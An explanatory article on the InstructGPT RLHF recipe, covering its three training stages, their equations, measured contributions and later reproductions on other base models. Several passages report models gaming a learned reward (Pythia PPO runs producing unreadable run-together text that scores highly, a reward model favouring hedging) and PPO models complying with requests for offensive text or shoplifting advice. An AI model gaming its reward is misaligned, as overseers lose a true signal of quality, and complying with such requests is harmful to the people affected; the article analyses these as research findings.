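# Does the InstructGPT recipe for RLHF generalise, and which of its stages matter most?

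## What is the InstructGPT recipe, and how can one tell which stage matters?

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI presented in January 2022 and made the default on its paid interface for developers. OpenAI built the models by further training GPT-3, which could only predict text, in three stages. First, GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that people had written. Next, a second model learned to predict which of several answers people would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 learned to write answers that the second model scored highly. This method is the best-known form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well under a reward that stands in for human preferences. Earlier researchers had used RLHF on Atari games and on summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied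 it to almost anything a customer might type.

Other groups have since copied, shortened and rearranged the recipe. Their work raises the questions of whether the recipe does as well with other starting models and amounts of data, and which stage contributes most to its results. Answering either question clearly requires an exact definition of each stage.

### What a base model does with an instruction

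A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), mostly on text from the web. When given an instruction, it continues the text as a document might. For example, a base model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

GPT-3 did much the same when Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. It wrote three more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in a short program was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options without picking one. They chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, but GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time. Fortune (2022) reported that when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might simply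 write similar phrases. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that the model was guessing how the text would continue "on a random webpage".

So GPT-3 is often able to follow an instruction but does not tend to do so. Placing a few worked examples before the instruction made it noticeably better at this, even without further training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The published compute figures are consistent with this. Supervised training of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

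Lambert thinks this picture holds only when post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) is light. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, took about 5% as many GPU-hours as its pretraining, and the share has been growing since. But the picture is plausible for a recipe as light as InstructGPT's, and it implies that what a stage contributes will depend on what the base model already contains.

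### Supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers, the contractors wrote demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts. Of those prompts, 1,430 came from customers and 11,295 from the contractors. The total somewhat overstates the variety, because OpenAI made several training examples from one instruction by attaching different sample cases.

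The loss is the average surprise of the model at each token of the demonstration. In the notation of Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, lightly adapted and with a minus sign to turn their objective into a loss, it is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

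Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its demonstration, $|y|$ is the demonstration's length in tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The policy, meaning the model in training, has weights $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi$ is the probability it assigns to a token. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $D_{\text{SFT}}$. A token assigned probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one assigned 0.9 adds 0.11.

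This is the pretraining loss on different data. Practitioners usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns only to write answers. Every remaining token in every demonstration counts equally, and the formula has no term that marks an answer as bad.

Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations. Judged by loss on held-out examples, the model was overfitting after one pass, but human ratings kept improving with more. They therefore chose the final SFT model by its score under the reward model from the next stage. Because that reward model is trained on preference data, even the "SFT alone" model in their comparisons was selected using preference data.

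### The reward model

A reward model gives an answer a single score. To train it, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts, of which 26,584 came from customers. Ranking is an efficient way to label because $K$ ranked answers contain $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The whole dataset thus held between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less the ties, which OpenAI dropped.

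The reward model is itself a language model, with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a number. OpenAI used a single reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of every size (1.3, 6 and 175 billion), because training was unstable at 175 billion. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

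where $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, $D$ is the set of comparisons and $\binom{K}{2}$ is another way to write $K(K-1)/2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Applied to the difference between two scores, it gives the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first answer. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model.

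Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1.0, the predicted preference is $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. Had the labeller chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have narrowed the gap between the scores and eventually reversed it. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same prediction and loss, because both depend only on the difference. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI set it so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

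Each answer in a ranking appears in several pairs, and when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one update, which is also why the formula divides by the number of pairs.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The last stage needs no human labels. OpenAI took 31,144 customer prompts, let the policy write an answer to each, scored the answer with the reward model and adjusted the policy to raise the score. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

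$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi(x)\right]$$

The first average is over $D_{\pi_\phi}$, the prompts and the policy's own answers to them. The reference model, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The logarithm is positive when the policy has become more likely than the reference model to write this answer, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. This term is called the KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. The penalty exists because a reward model only approximates human judgement. If training optimises the reward model's score too far, the score keeps rising while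 the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

An answer might have a reward of 2.0 and a log-probability ratio of 8, which means the policy is now about 3,000 times as likely as the reference model to write it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.8, which leaves a score of 1.2. A plainer answer with a reward of 1.5 and a log-probability ratio of 1 would score higher, at 1.4. OpenAI used a much smaller $\beta$ of 0.02, under which the first answer scores higher, at 1.84 against 1.48.

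The last term is optional. $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is text from GPT-3's original training data, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the objective gives to predicting that text. OpenAI added the term because training without it lowered the policy's performance on public benchmarks, a drop that researchers call the alignment tax. The model is called "PPO" when $\gamma = 0$ and "PPO-ptx" when $\gamma = 27.8$. "InstructGPT" normally refers to PPO-ptx.

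PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the algorithm that climbs this objective. A further network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in an answer, and the difference between outcome and estimate is the advantage, $A$. If $\rho$ is the probability of a token now divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

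where "clip" holds $\rho$ between the two limits. OpenAI set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, the formula goes flat and that batch of answers can push it no further. The cost of all this is considerable: as Wang and colleagues point out, four models (policy, reference, reward and value) must sit in memory at once, while the policy writes fresh answers for every round of updates. Ouyang and colleagues sampled 256,000 answers in all, about eight per prompt.

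The InstructGPT policy started from a different SFT model than the one described above. This model was trained for only two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

### Alternatives to parts of the recipe

Most later work changes one part of this process. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs by widening the gap in probability between the better answer and the worse one, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that drops the value model and compares each sampled answer with the others to the same prompt. Best-of-N samples N answers from the policy and gives the user the one that the reward model scores highest, with no further training of the policy. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on its own highest-scoring answers. Reinforcement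 learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with preference labels from an AI model instead of people. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from a program that checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing a number or running a test.

### Win rates and judges

Researchers mostly measure the effect of these methods on open-ended helpfulness by win rate, which is how often judges prefer one model's answers to another's on the same prompts. A win rate of 50 per cent means no difference overall. Ouyang and colleagues compared each of their models with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model because its performance was near the middle of the group. They used prompts from customers who had contributed no training data.

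The same improvement raises a model's win rate less when the model already wins most comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a model equal to its opponent wins 50% of the time, and models one, two and three log-odds units better win 73%, 88% and 95%. The first unit therefore adds 23 percentage points, the second 15 and the third 7. Against a weak opponent, a late stage of training will look less useful than an early one even when it improves the model just as much.

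The results also depend on the human judges. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. OpenAI told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished models.

Many newer comparisons use an AI judge, a language model that receives a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. An AI judge is far cheaper than a team of contractors, but Lambert notes that GPT-4, long a common judge, is biased towards longer answers and answers that resemble its own. If the same judge also labelled the training data, a policy may have a high win rate mainly because it has learned to match that judge's preferences. Human judges pose a similar problem, and OpenAI checked for it by hiring a second group of labellers who had produced no training data.

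### Three tests of a stage's importance

How much a stage matters can be measured in at least three ways: by how much quality improves when the stage is added as the recipe is built up, by how much it drops when the stage is left out of the complete recipe, or by how much it drops when the stage is replaced with something cheaper.

These tests can disagree. The numbers in the table are invented. Suppose that, on a quality scale from 0 to 100, the base model scores 20, SFT raises the score to 50, using a reward model to pick the best of several answers raises it to 60, and PPO raises it to 66.

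| Stage | Gain when added in sequence | Loss when removed from the full recipe | Loss when something cheaper replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | **30** (20 to 50) | 10 (PPO straight from the base model: 56) | 2 (1,000 demonstrations: 64) |
| Reward model | 10 (50 to 60) | **16** (PPO has no reward to pursue: 50) | 3 (AI labels: 63) |
| PPO | 6 (60 to 66) | 6 (best-of-N only: 60) | **5** (rejection sampling: 61) |

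A different stage ranks first in each test. Adding SFT first gains 30, but removing it loses only 10, because in this example reinforcement learning can teach much of the same behaviour. The build-up test credits that shared gain to SFT because SFT comes earlier. Removing the reward model also disables PPO, so the loss from removing it includes PPO's gain. PPO ranks last in the first two tests but is the hardest stage to replace cheaply. A laboratory deciding where to spend its money would care most about the right-hand column, while someone trying to explain the finished model's behaviour would look first at the other two.

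In real recipes too, a stage can seem essential when judged by the effect of removing it, but less important when judged by the effect of economising on it. Lambert writes that most later stages cannot run without some basic ability to follow instructions, so removing SFT would do great damage. He also writes that later stages can recover from some noise in the SFT data, so spending less effort on that data would do little harm. The claim about removal does not hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues recount that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming to draw long chains of reasoning from a base model, with no supervised examples of reasoning.

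The original InstructGPT experiment mainly added stages one at a time, from GPT-3 to SFT to PPO. The PPO models started from a different SFT model than the one they were compared with, so the difference between them is not due only to reinforcement learning.

### What it would mean for the recipe to generalise

The recipe generalises across base models if the same stages, applied to a model with different pretraining, produce the same improvement over that model's own starting point. Comparing finished models can't show this, since a better base model may win despite worse post-training. InstructGPT covers three sizes of one model family. A newer base model whose pretraining data already contained many questions with good answers might gain less from SFT, and the stages' order of importance could change even if the final model were excellent.

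For data, the question is whether each stage's gain grows, levels off or reverses as its own dataset gets larger. The three datasets have to be considered separately, and comparisons depend on what is counted. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Its SFT dataset was roughly eighty times the size of InstructGPT's, which had 12,725 demonstrations. Their preference datasets may be close in size, because InstructGPT's 33,207 ranked prompts could yield up to 1.2 million pairs, but pairs from one ranking overlap heavily and provide less information than the same number of independent pairs.

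## What did each stage contribute in the original experiment?

Each step of the recipe improved helpfulness. OpenAI's labellers liked the PPO models most, then the SFT model, then GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, and plain GPT-3 least. But the SFT model did about as well as the full recipe, or better, at avoiding made-up facts and toxicity, and PPO made reading comprehension much worse until OpenAI changed the training objective.

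### Helpfulness

In Ouyang and colleagues' direct comparisons of 175-billion-parameter models, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points), to GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time (plus or minus 4), and to the SFT model 73% of the time (plus or minus 2). They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the worked examples. Two researchers on the paper had each spent an hour looking for the best examples, and OpenAI used the reward model to choose the final set.

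The test prompts favoured InstructGPT because customers had written them for an earlier model that already followed instructions. The researchers therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results changed little, though PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes. The models had also not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained them. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the labellers predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on.

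A further comparison changed only the supervised data, and it showed that for SFT, resemblance to the prompts users send mattered far more than volume. FLAN and T0 are large collections of academic language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 896,000 examples from each. The resulting models were about as good as GPT-3 given worked examples, but worse than the SFT model, which had learned from 12,725 prompts. The FLAN model won 30% of comparisons against the SFT model, and the T0 model won 27%. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's reward-model score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the losses to the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended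 writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

These win rates allow only a tentative split of the credit for helpfulness between SFT and PPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the PPO model's 85% win rate over GPT-3 is a lead of 1.73 log-odds units, and its 73.4% win rate over the SFT model is a lead of 1.02. That leaves about 0.72 for SFT, which would mean that the SFT model beats GPT-3 about 67% of the time and that PPO contributed the larger share.

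But the arithmetic fails where one can check it. Adding InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model to the SFT model's lead over FLAN gives InstructGPT a predicted win rate of 87% against FLAN, but the actual rate was 78%. Against T0, the predicted rate is 88% and the actual rate was 79%. In both cases the direct comparison showed only about two-thirds of the predicted lead. If the 85% figure understates InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 to the same degree, the SFT model would beat GPT-3 about 83% of the time, which would make SFT the larger contributor. Both stages clearly helped a great deal, but the published win rates do not show which helped more.

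Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the preference data. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, and then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned to reward hedging.

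### Gains against compute

PPO with pretraining data took about twelve times as much compute as SFT, though both took far less than pretraining. Since the small InstructGPT beat a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that further work on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' prompts. The compute figures leave out the contractors' time, which was a large part of what the recipe required.

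These proportions date from 2022. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe the InstructGPT period as having a single pipeline, and say that large-scale reinforcement learning became the centrepiece of post-training with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

The first two rows below show human ratings of answers to customer prompts, which OpenAI published for all model sizes combined. The other rows show Ouyang and colleagues' automatic scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

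| Outcome | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up facts (lower is better) | 41% | 8% | – | 17% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | – | 90% |
| TruthfulQA answers both true and informative | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| Toxicity with no instruction (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity when asked to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
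| Toxicity when asked to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Gender neutrality on Winogender (1 is neutral) | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |

In the experiment's best-known safety result, InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3, in 21% of answers against 41%. (OpenAI's blog post gives 17% for InstructGPT.) The figure covers tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the source text. The SFT model made up facts in only 8% of its answers, so SFT accounts for the whole improvement, and the rate at least doubled after PPO. One plausible reason, though this is a guess, is that OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they ranked answers for training, so the reward model may have favoured fuller answers over strictly faithful ones. Summaries and questions about a given text made up only about 7% of customer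 prompts.

The TruthfulQA results suggest the opposite. The benchmark contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. SFT raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but nearly half of those true answers were uninformative. After PPO, 75% of answers were both true and informative. However, the paper's acknowledgements credit Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's creators, with pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains from PPO. Human raters found improvements that Ouyang and colleagues call small but significant, but rated the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model slightly below GPT-3 of the same size. The results also depended on the prompt. When OpenAI told the 6-billion-parameter PPO model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 93% of its answers were true but only 19% were both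 true and informative.

For toxicity, OpenAI had the models continue 5,000 sentence openings, many of them offensive, and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3, but SFT accounted for nearly all of that reduction. Without the instruction, InstructGPT was no longer less toxic than GPT-3, though the SFT model still was, by a smaller margin. When OpenAI asked for offensive text, both PPO models became much more toxic than GPT-3, while the SFT model was slightly less toxic. PPO seems to have made the model more obedient, including to harmful instructions.

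Human raters judged continuations of 1,729 of these openings and also found the SFT model the least toxic. But they liked its continuations least and thought they followed worst from the openings. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the model may have written very short or broken text. If so, its low toxicity is partly a result of writing very little.

None of this training taught the models to refuse. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and befriending an employee. Labellers had put helpfulness first, so the experiment did not test PPO with a reward that favoured refusing such requests.

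The recipe barely changed measured bias. Winogender uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a mechanic. The score is the entropy of the model's choice in bits, where 1 means no preference and 0 means complete certainty. GPT-3 and InstructGPT scored almost the same, and the SFT model scored well below both. CrowS-Pairs, a larger test that also covers ethnicity, showed the same pattern (0.410 for GPT-3, 0.241 for SFT and 0.413 for InstructGPT). A low score does not necessarily mean more stereotyping, because Ouyang and colleagues noticed that models following an instruction became more certain of their choices whether or not those choices were stereotyped.

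### The alignment tax

Both stages lowered GPT-3's performance on older benchmarks, and PPO usually lowered it more. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension and score an answer by how much its words overlap with the expected ones. The last two rows show results from a French-to-English translation test. All figures are for models with 175 billion parameters, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
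|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no examples in the prompt | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

DROP is the exception, because most of the loss without examples had already appeared in the SFT model. With examples, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3, which suggests that it could still do the task but no longer answered in the terse form that the scoring requires. The PPO model's losses on SQuAD and translation are harder to explain this way, because examples did not restore its scores. On RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, accuracy without examples instead rose from 56% for GPT-3 to 70% for the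 PPO model.

Mixing in pretraining text restored performance on SQuAD and DROP much better than strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near its starting point. OpenAI tested both on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. With a pretraining weight $\gamma$ of 20 or more, the model recovered on both benchmarks and lost little reward. When OpenAI instead raised the KL coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, with GPT-3 as the reference model, SQuAD and DROP scores did not fully recover and the reward fell sharply.

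The training objective may explain this. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from GPT-3 only on the policy's own answers to customer prompts. A model can stay close to GPT-3 on those answers and still behave differently on a passage from SQuAD, which isn't used in PPO. The penalty also discourages every change to the customer answers, including improvements that the reward model would score higher. The pretraining term is computed on a broad sample of other text, so it leaves those answers comparatively free to change.

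The KL penalty was still useful, because human ratings were poor without it and best when its coefficient was 0.01 to 0.02. The pretraining mix doubled PPO's training time, and the largest model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP and translation. When OpenAI trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuAD fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below. Labellers' preferences hardly changed with the mix, however, so adding it caused little loss of helpfulness.

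### How far the design separates the stages

The comparison between the SFT model and InstructGPT looks like a test of reinforcement learning, but several other things differ between them.

PPO began from a more lightly trained SFT model than the one in the comparisons, but this probably matters little. OpenAI tried starting models trained for one or two passes over the demonstrations, with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text mixed in. The 10% mix stood out somewhat, but human ratings after PPO were not very sensitive to the choice. PPO therefore did not need a heavily trained SFT model, though these results leave open whether it needed SFT at all.

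The difference in prompts is a more serious confound. The labellers judged the finished models on customer prompts, which made up only 11% of the SFT prompts but 80% of the reward model's and all of PPO's. Some of PPO's advantage may therefore come from training on the kind of prompt used in the evaluation. InstructGPT's training also used the labellers' rankings, which had influenced the SFT model only through the choice of its final checkpoint. OpenAI chose the final PPO models by human ratings, and this may have helped them slightly because such ratings measure more directly what the labellers would later judge.

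The stages also depend on each other's output. Most of the answers that labellers ranked came from SFT models, so removing SFT would have changed both the reward model and the starting policy.

Ouyang and colleagues report none of the three experiments that would have separated these influences. Running PPO directly on GPT-3 would have shown what SFT adds to the full recipe. Using best-of-N instead of PPO would have shown how much of the gain was available from the reward model alone. Spending the ranking budget on more demonstrations would have tested preference data against an equal amount of supervised data. Ouyang and colleagues also left to future work expert iteration, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own best answers, and simple imitation of the better answers in the comparison data.

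### The models OpenAI sold

By then OpenAI was already selling models trained by imitation of good answers. The post that announced InstructGPT as the new default describes PPO, but a footnote adds that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" method, which OpenAI promised to describe later. The description came in a web page called "Model index for researchers". CSDN's *GPT3.5, InstructGPT和ChatGPT的关系*, a Chinese version of the index, lists three kinds of training:

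| Training method | Deployed models |
|---|---|
| SFT on human demonstrations | davinci-instruct-beta |
| FeedME: SFT on demonstrations and on model answers that labellers rated 7 out of 7 | text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002, text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 |
| PPO against a reward model | text-davinci-003 |

FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", is close to rejection sampling, except that a person judges the outputs instead of a reward model. Until text-davinci-003 appeared in November 2022, PPO was not part of the final training of the main instruction-following models available to customers.

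Many researchers had assumed otherwise. One writer spent months attributing text-davinci-002's odd behaviour to RLHF, then corrected the mistake in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In a later forum thread, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one participant calls the episode a definitive case of lying. Another replies that OpenAI told no explicit lie but did little as an organisation to clear up an easy misreading. The footnote supports the second view, though it was easy to miss.

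Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 looks like the missing test of PPO against supervised training. Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* places both in the GPT-3.5 series, which was trained on a mix of text and code, and describes the later model as an improvement on the earlier one. In The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, Jan Leike described text-davinci-003 as scoring higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model. This is consistent with PPO improving how a model answers more than what it can do.

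Comparing the pair is still a poor experiment. According to the index, even models trained with the same method might have learned from different data. Leike also told a LessWrong commenter that the top-rated answers for FeedME came from a mix of previously trained models. Some of those may have been PPO models, in which case text-davinci-002 had learned indirectly from reinforcement learning.

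## Does the recipe work on other base models?

The recipe has worked on other base models in most published tests, once researchers retuned it. Preference training after SFT has improved Pythia, Llama, OLMo and SmolLM models, from four developers. The order of the stages has carried over much better than the learning rates and other settings. There is less evidence for the original PPO stage than for the other stages, because most later recipes replaced it.

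### OpenAI's summarisation pipeline on Pythia

The closest reproduction is of InstructGPT's predecessor, a 2020 OpenAI project that used the same three stages to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt that pipeline on Pythia, a family of open base models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They chose summaries because short texts make training fast and bad summaries are easy to spot. InstructGPT's tasks are much harder to judge, since an answer may be hundreds of lines of code.

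Huang and colleagues reused OpenAI's 116,722 posts with human-written summaries for SFT and its 92,858 human comparisons for the reward model. During PPO the policy wrote a million summaries, going through the posts between eight and nine times. They ran each stage at each model size with four random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance. They used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, for every stage and model size, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate rate for each stage.

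The judge was GPT-3.5, which compared each model's summary with the human-written one. The results improved with size:

| Pythia model | Reward model accuracy, Reddit | Reward model accuracy, news | Reward model agreement with GPT-3.5 | PPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 62.7% | about 40% | two runs won under 20% of comparisons |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 66.5% | 73% | beat OpenAI's 1.3B model |
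| 6.9B | 68.9% | 68.6% | 77% | beat OpenAI's 1.3B model; best run won nearly 80% |

PPO models generally won more often than SFT models, but they also wrote longer summaries, which an AI judge may favour. At 6.9B, PPO was still ahead of SFT at every summary length. Both Pythia models that beat OpenAI's released model are at least twice its size, so their win shows that the pipeline works on Pythia, but not that it works as well there as on OpenAI's own base model.

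The results in the news column are also encouraging, because the reward models were trained only on Reddit posts, yet they predicted human choices between summaries of news articles almost as accurately as they did for Reddit summaries.

The two failed 1B runs are a clear case of over-optimisation. Their total reward, including the KL penalty, was higher than that of the other runs, but the policies had learned to run words together without spaces. In one run, the KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 85. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, that subtracts about 4.25 points of reward, so the reward model must have been adding more than that for unreadable text. A weak reward model is probably the cause, since the 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time. The shared learning rate could also have suited the larger models better.

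Huang and colleagues list 25 details that a reproduction has to get right, and several concern how an answer ends. Many programmers use one token both to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space in a batch. The training code then ignores that token, and the model never learns to stop. The reward model's training loss applies only at the end marker, so its score is meaningful only there. Huang and colleagues therefore gave any summary without an end marker a fixed reward of −1.

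They also turned off dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to keep PPO's arithmetic valid. Dropout changes token probabilities from one pass to the next, so PPO's ratio $\rho$ would differ from 1 before the policy had learned anything. They started the value model as a copy of the reward model, which gives the policy better guidance in its first updates. They explain how most of these details work but don't measure their effects. One exception is rescaling rewards, which made summaries shorter and less popular but made little difference to their popularity among summaries of equal length.

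These mistakes are unrelated to the base model, but anyone who made one when training a new base model could easily conclude that RLHF does not work on that model.

### One recipe on Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and SmolLM2

A broader test is to apply one published recipe to different base models. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) developed the *Tülu 3* recipe on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The Allen Institute for AI then applied it to its own OLMo 2 family (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). In *SmolTulu*, Alrashed (2024) applied it to SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face.

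Tülu 3 runs SFT, then DPO on preference pairs, then RLVR. It keeps InstructGPT's structure of demonstrations, preferences and reinforcement learning, but it never trains the policy to maximise a reward learned from preferences. It uses PPO only in the last stage, where the 1B and 32B OLMo 2 models use GRPO instead. These results therefore provide little evidence about InstructGPT's exact method.

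Each table cell gives the change in points after DPO, then the change after RLVR. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to open-ended requests over those of a fixed comparison model, adjusted for answer length. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and MATH contains competition problems. IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify, such as a required number of paragraphs. The averages cover somewhat different tests for Llama and OLMo 2.

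| Base model | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1, +0.4 | +21.1, +1.0 | +8.1, +3.3 | +10.5, +1.7 | +8.3, +1.3 | −5.9, −1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +3.6, 0.0 | +23.3, +0.2 | +2.4, 0.0 | +8.6, +0.7 | +0.5, +0.6 | −5.4, −0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +2.1, +1.1 | +19.4, +1.6 | +0.6, +1.3 | −3.5, +7.4 | +2.6, +1.0 | −2.2, +1.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +3.7, +2.1 | +7.1, −0.4 | +6.9, +9.3 | +0.9, +6.6 | +16.6, +3.0 | −3.3, −2.3 |
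| OLMo 2 7B | +4.5, +0.6 | +17.7, +1.2 | +8.0, +2.5 | +5.0, +2.2 | +6.1, −0.7 | −0.9, −0.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | +5.4, +1.4 | +26.8, +1.2 | +6.0, +5.1 | +5.7, +4.0 | +11.6, +2.4 | −4.0, −0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +7.1, 0.0 | +27.2, −1.3 | +7.3, +1.9 | +10.9, +2.9 | +11.4, +1.8 | −1.9, −6.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B (DPO only) | – | – | +2.6 | – | +6.7 | – |

Each stage contributes much the same on both large families. DPO produces nearly all of the improvement in open-ended helpfulness after SFT. RLVR raises MATH scores on all seven models but hardly improves their AlpacaEval 2 scores. All seven score highest on the safety tests straight after SFT.

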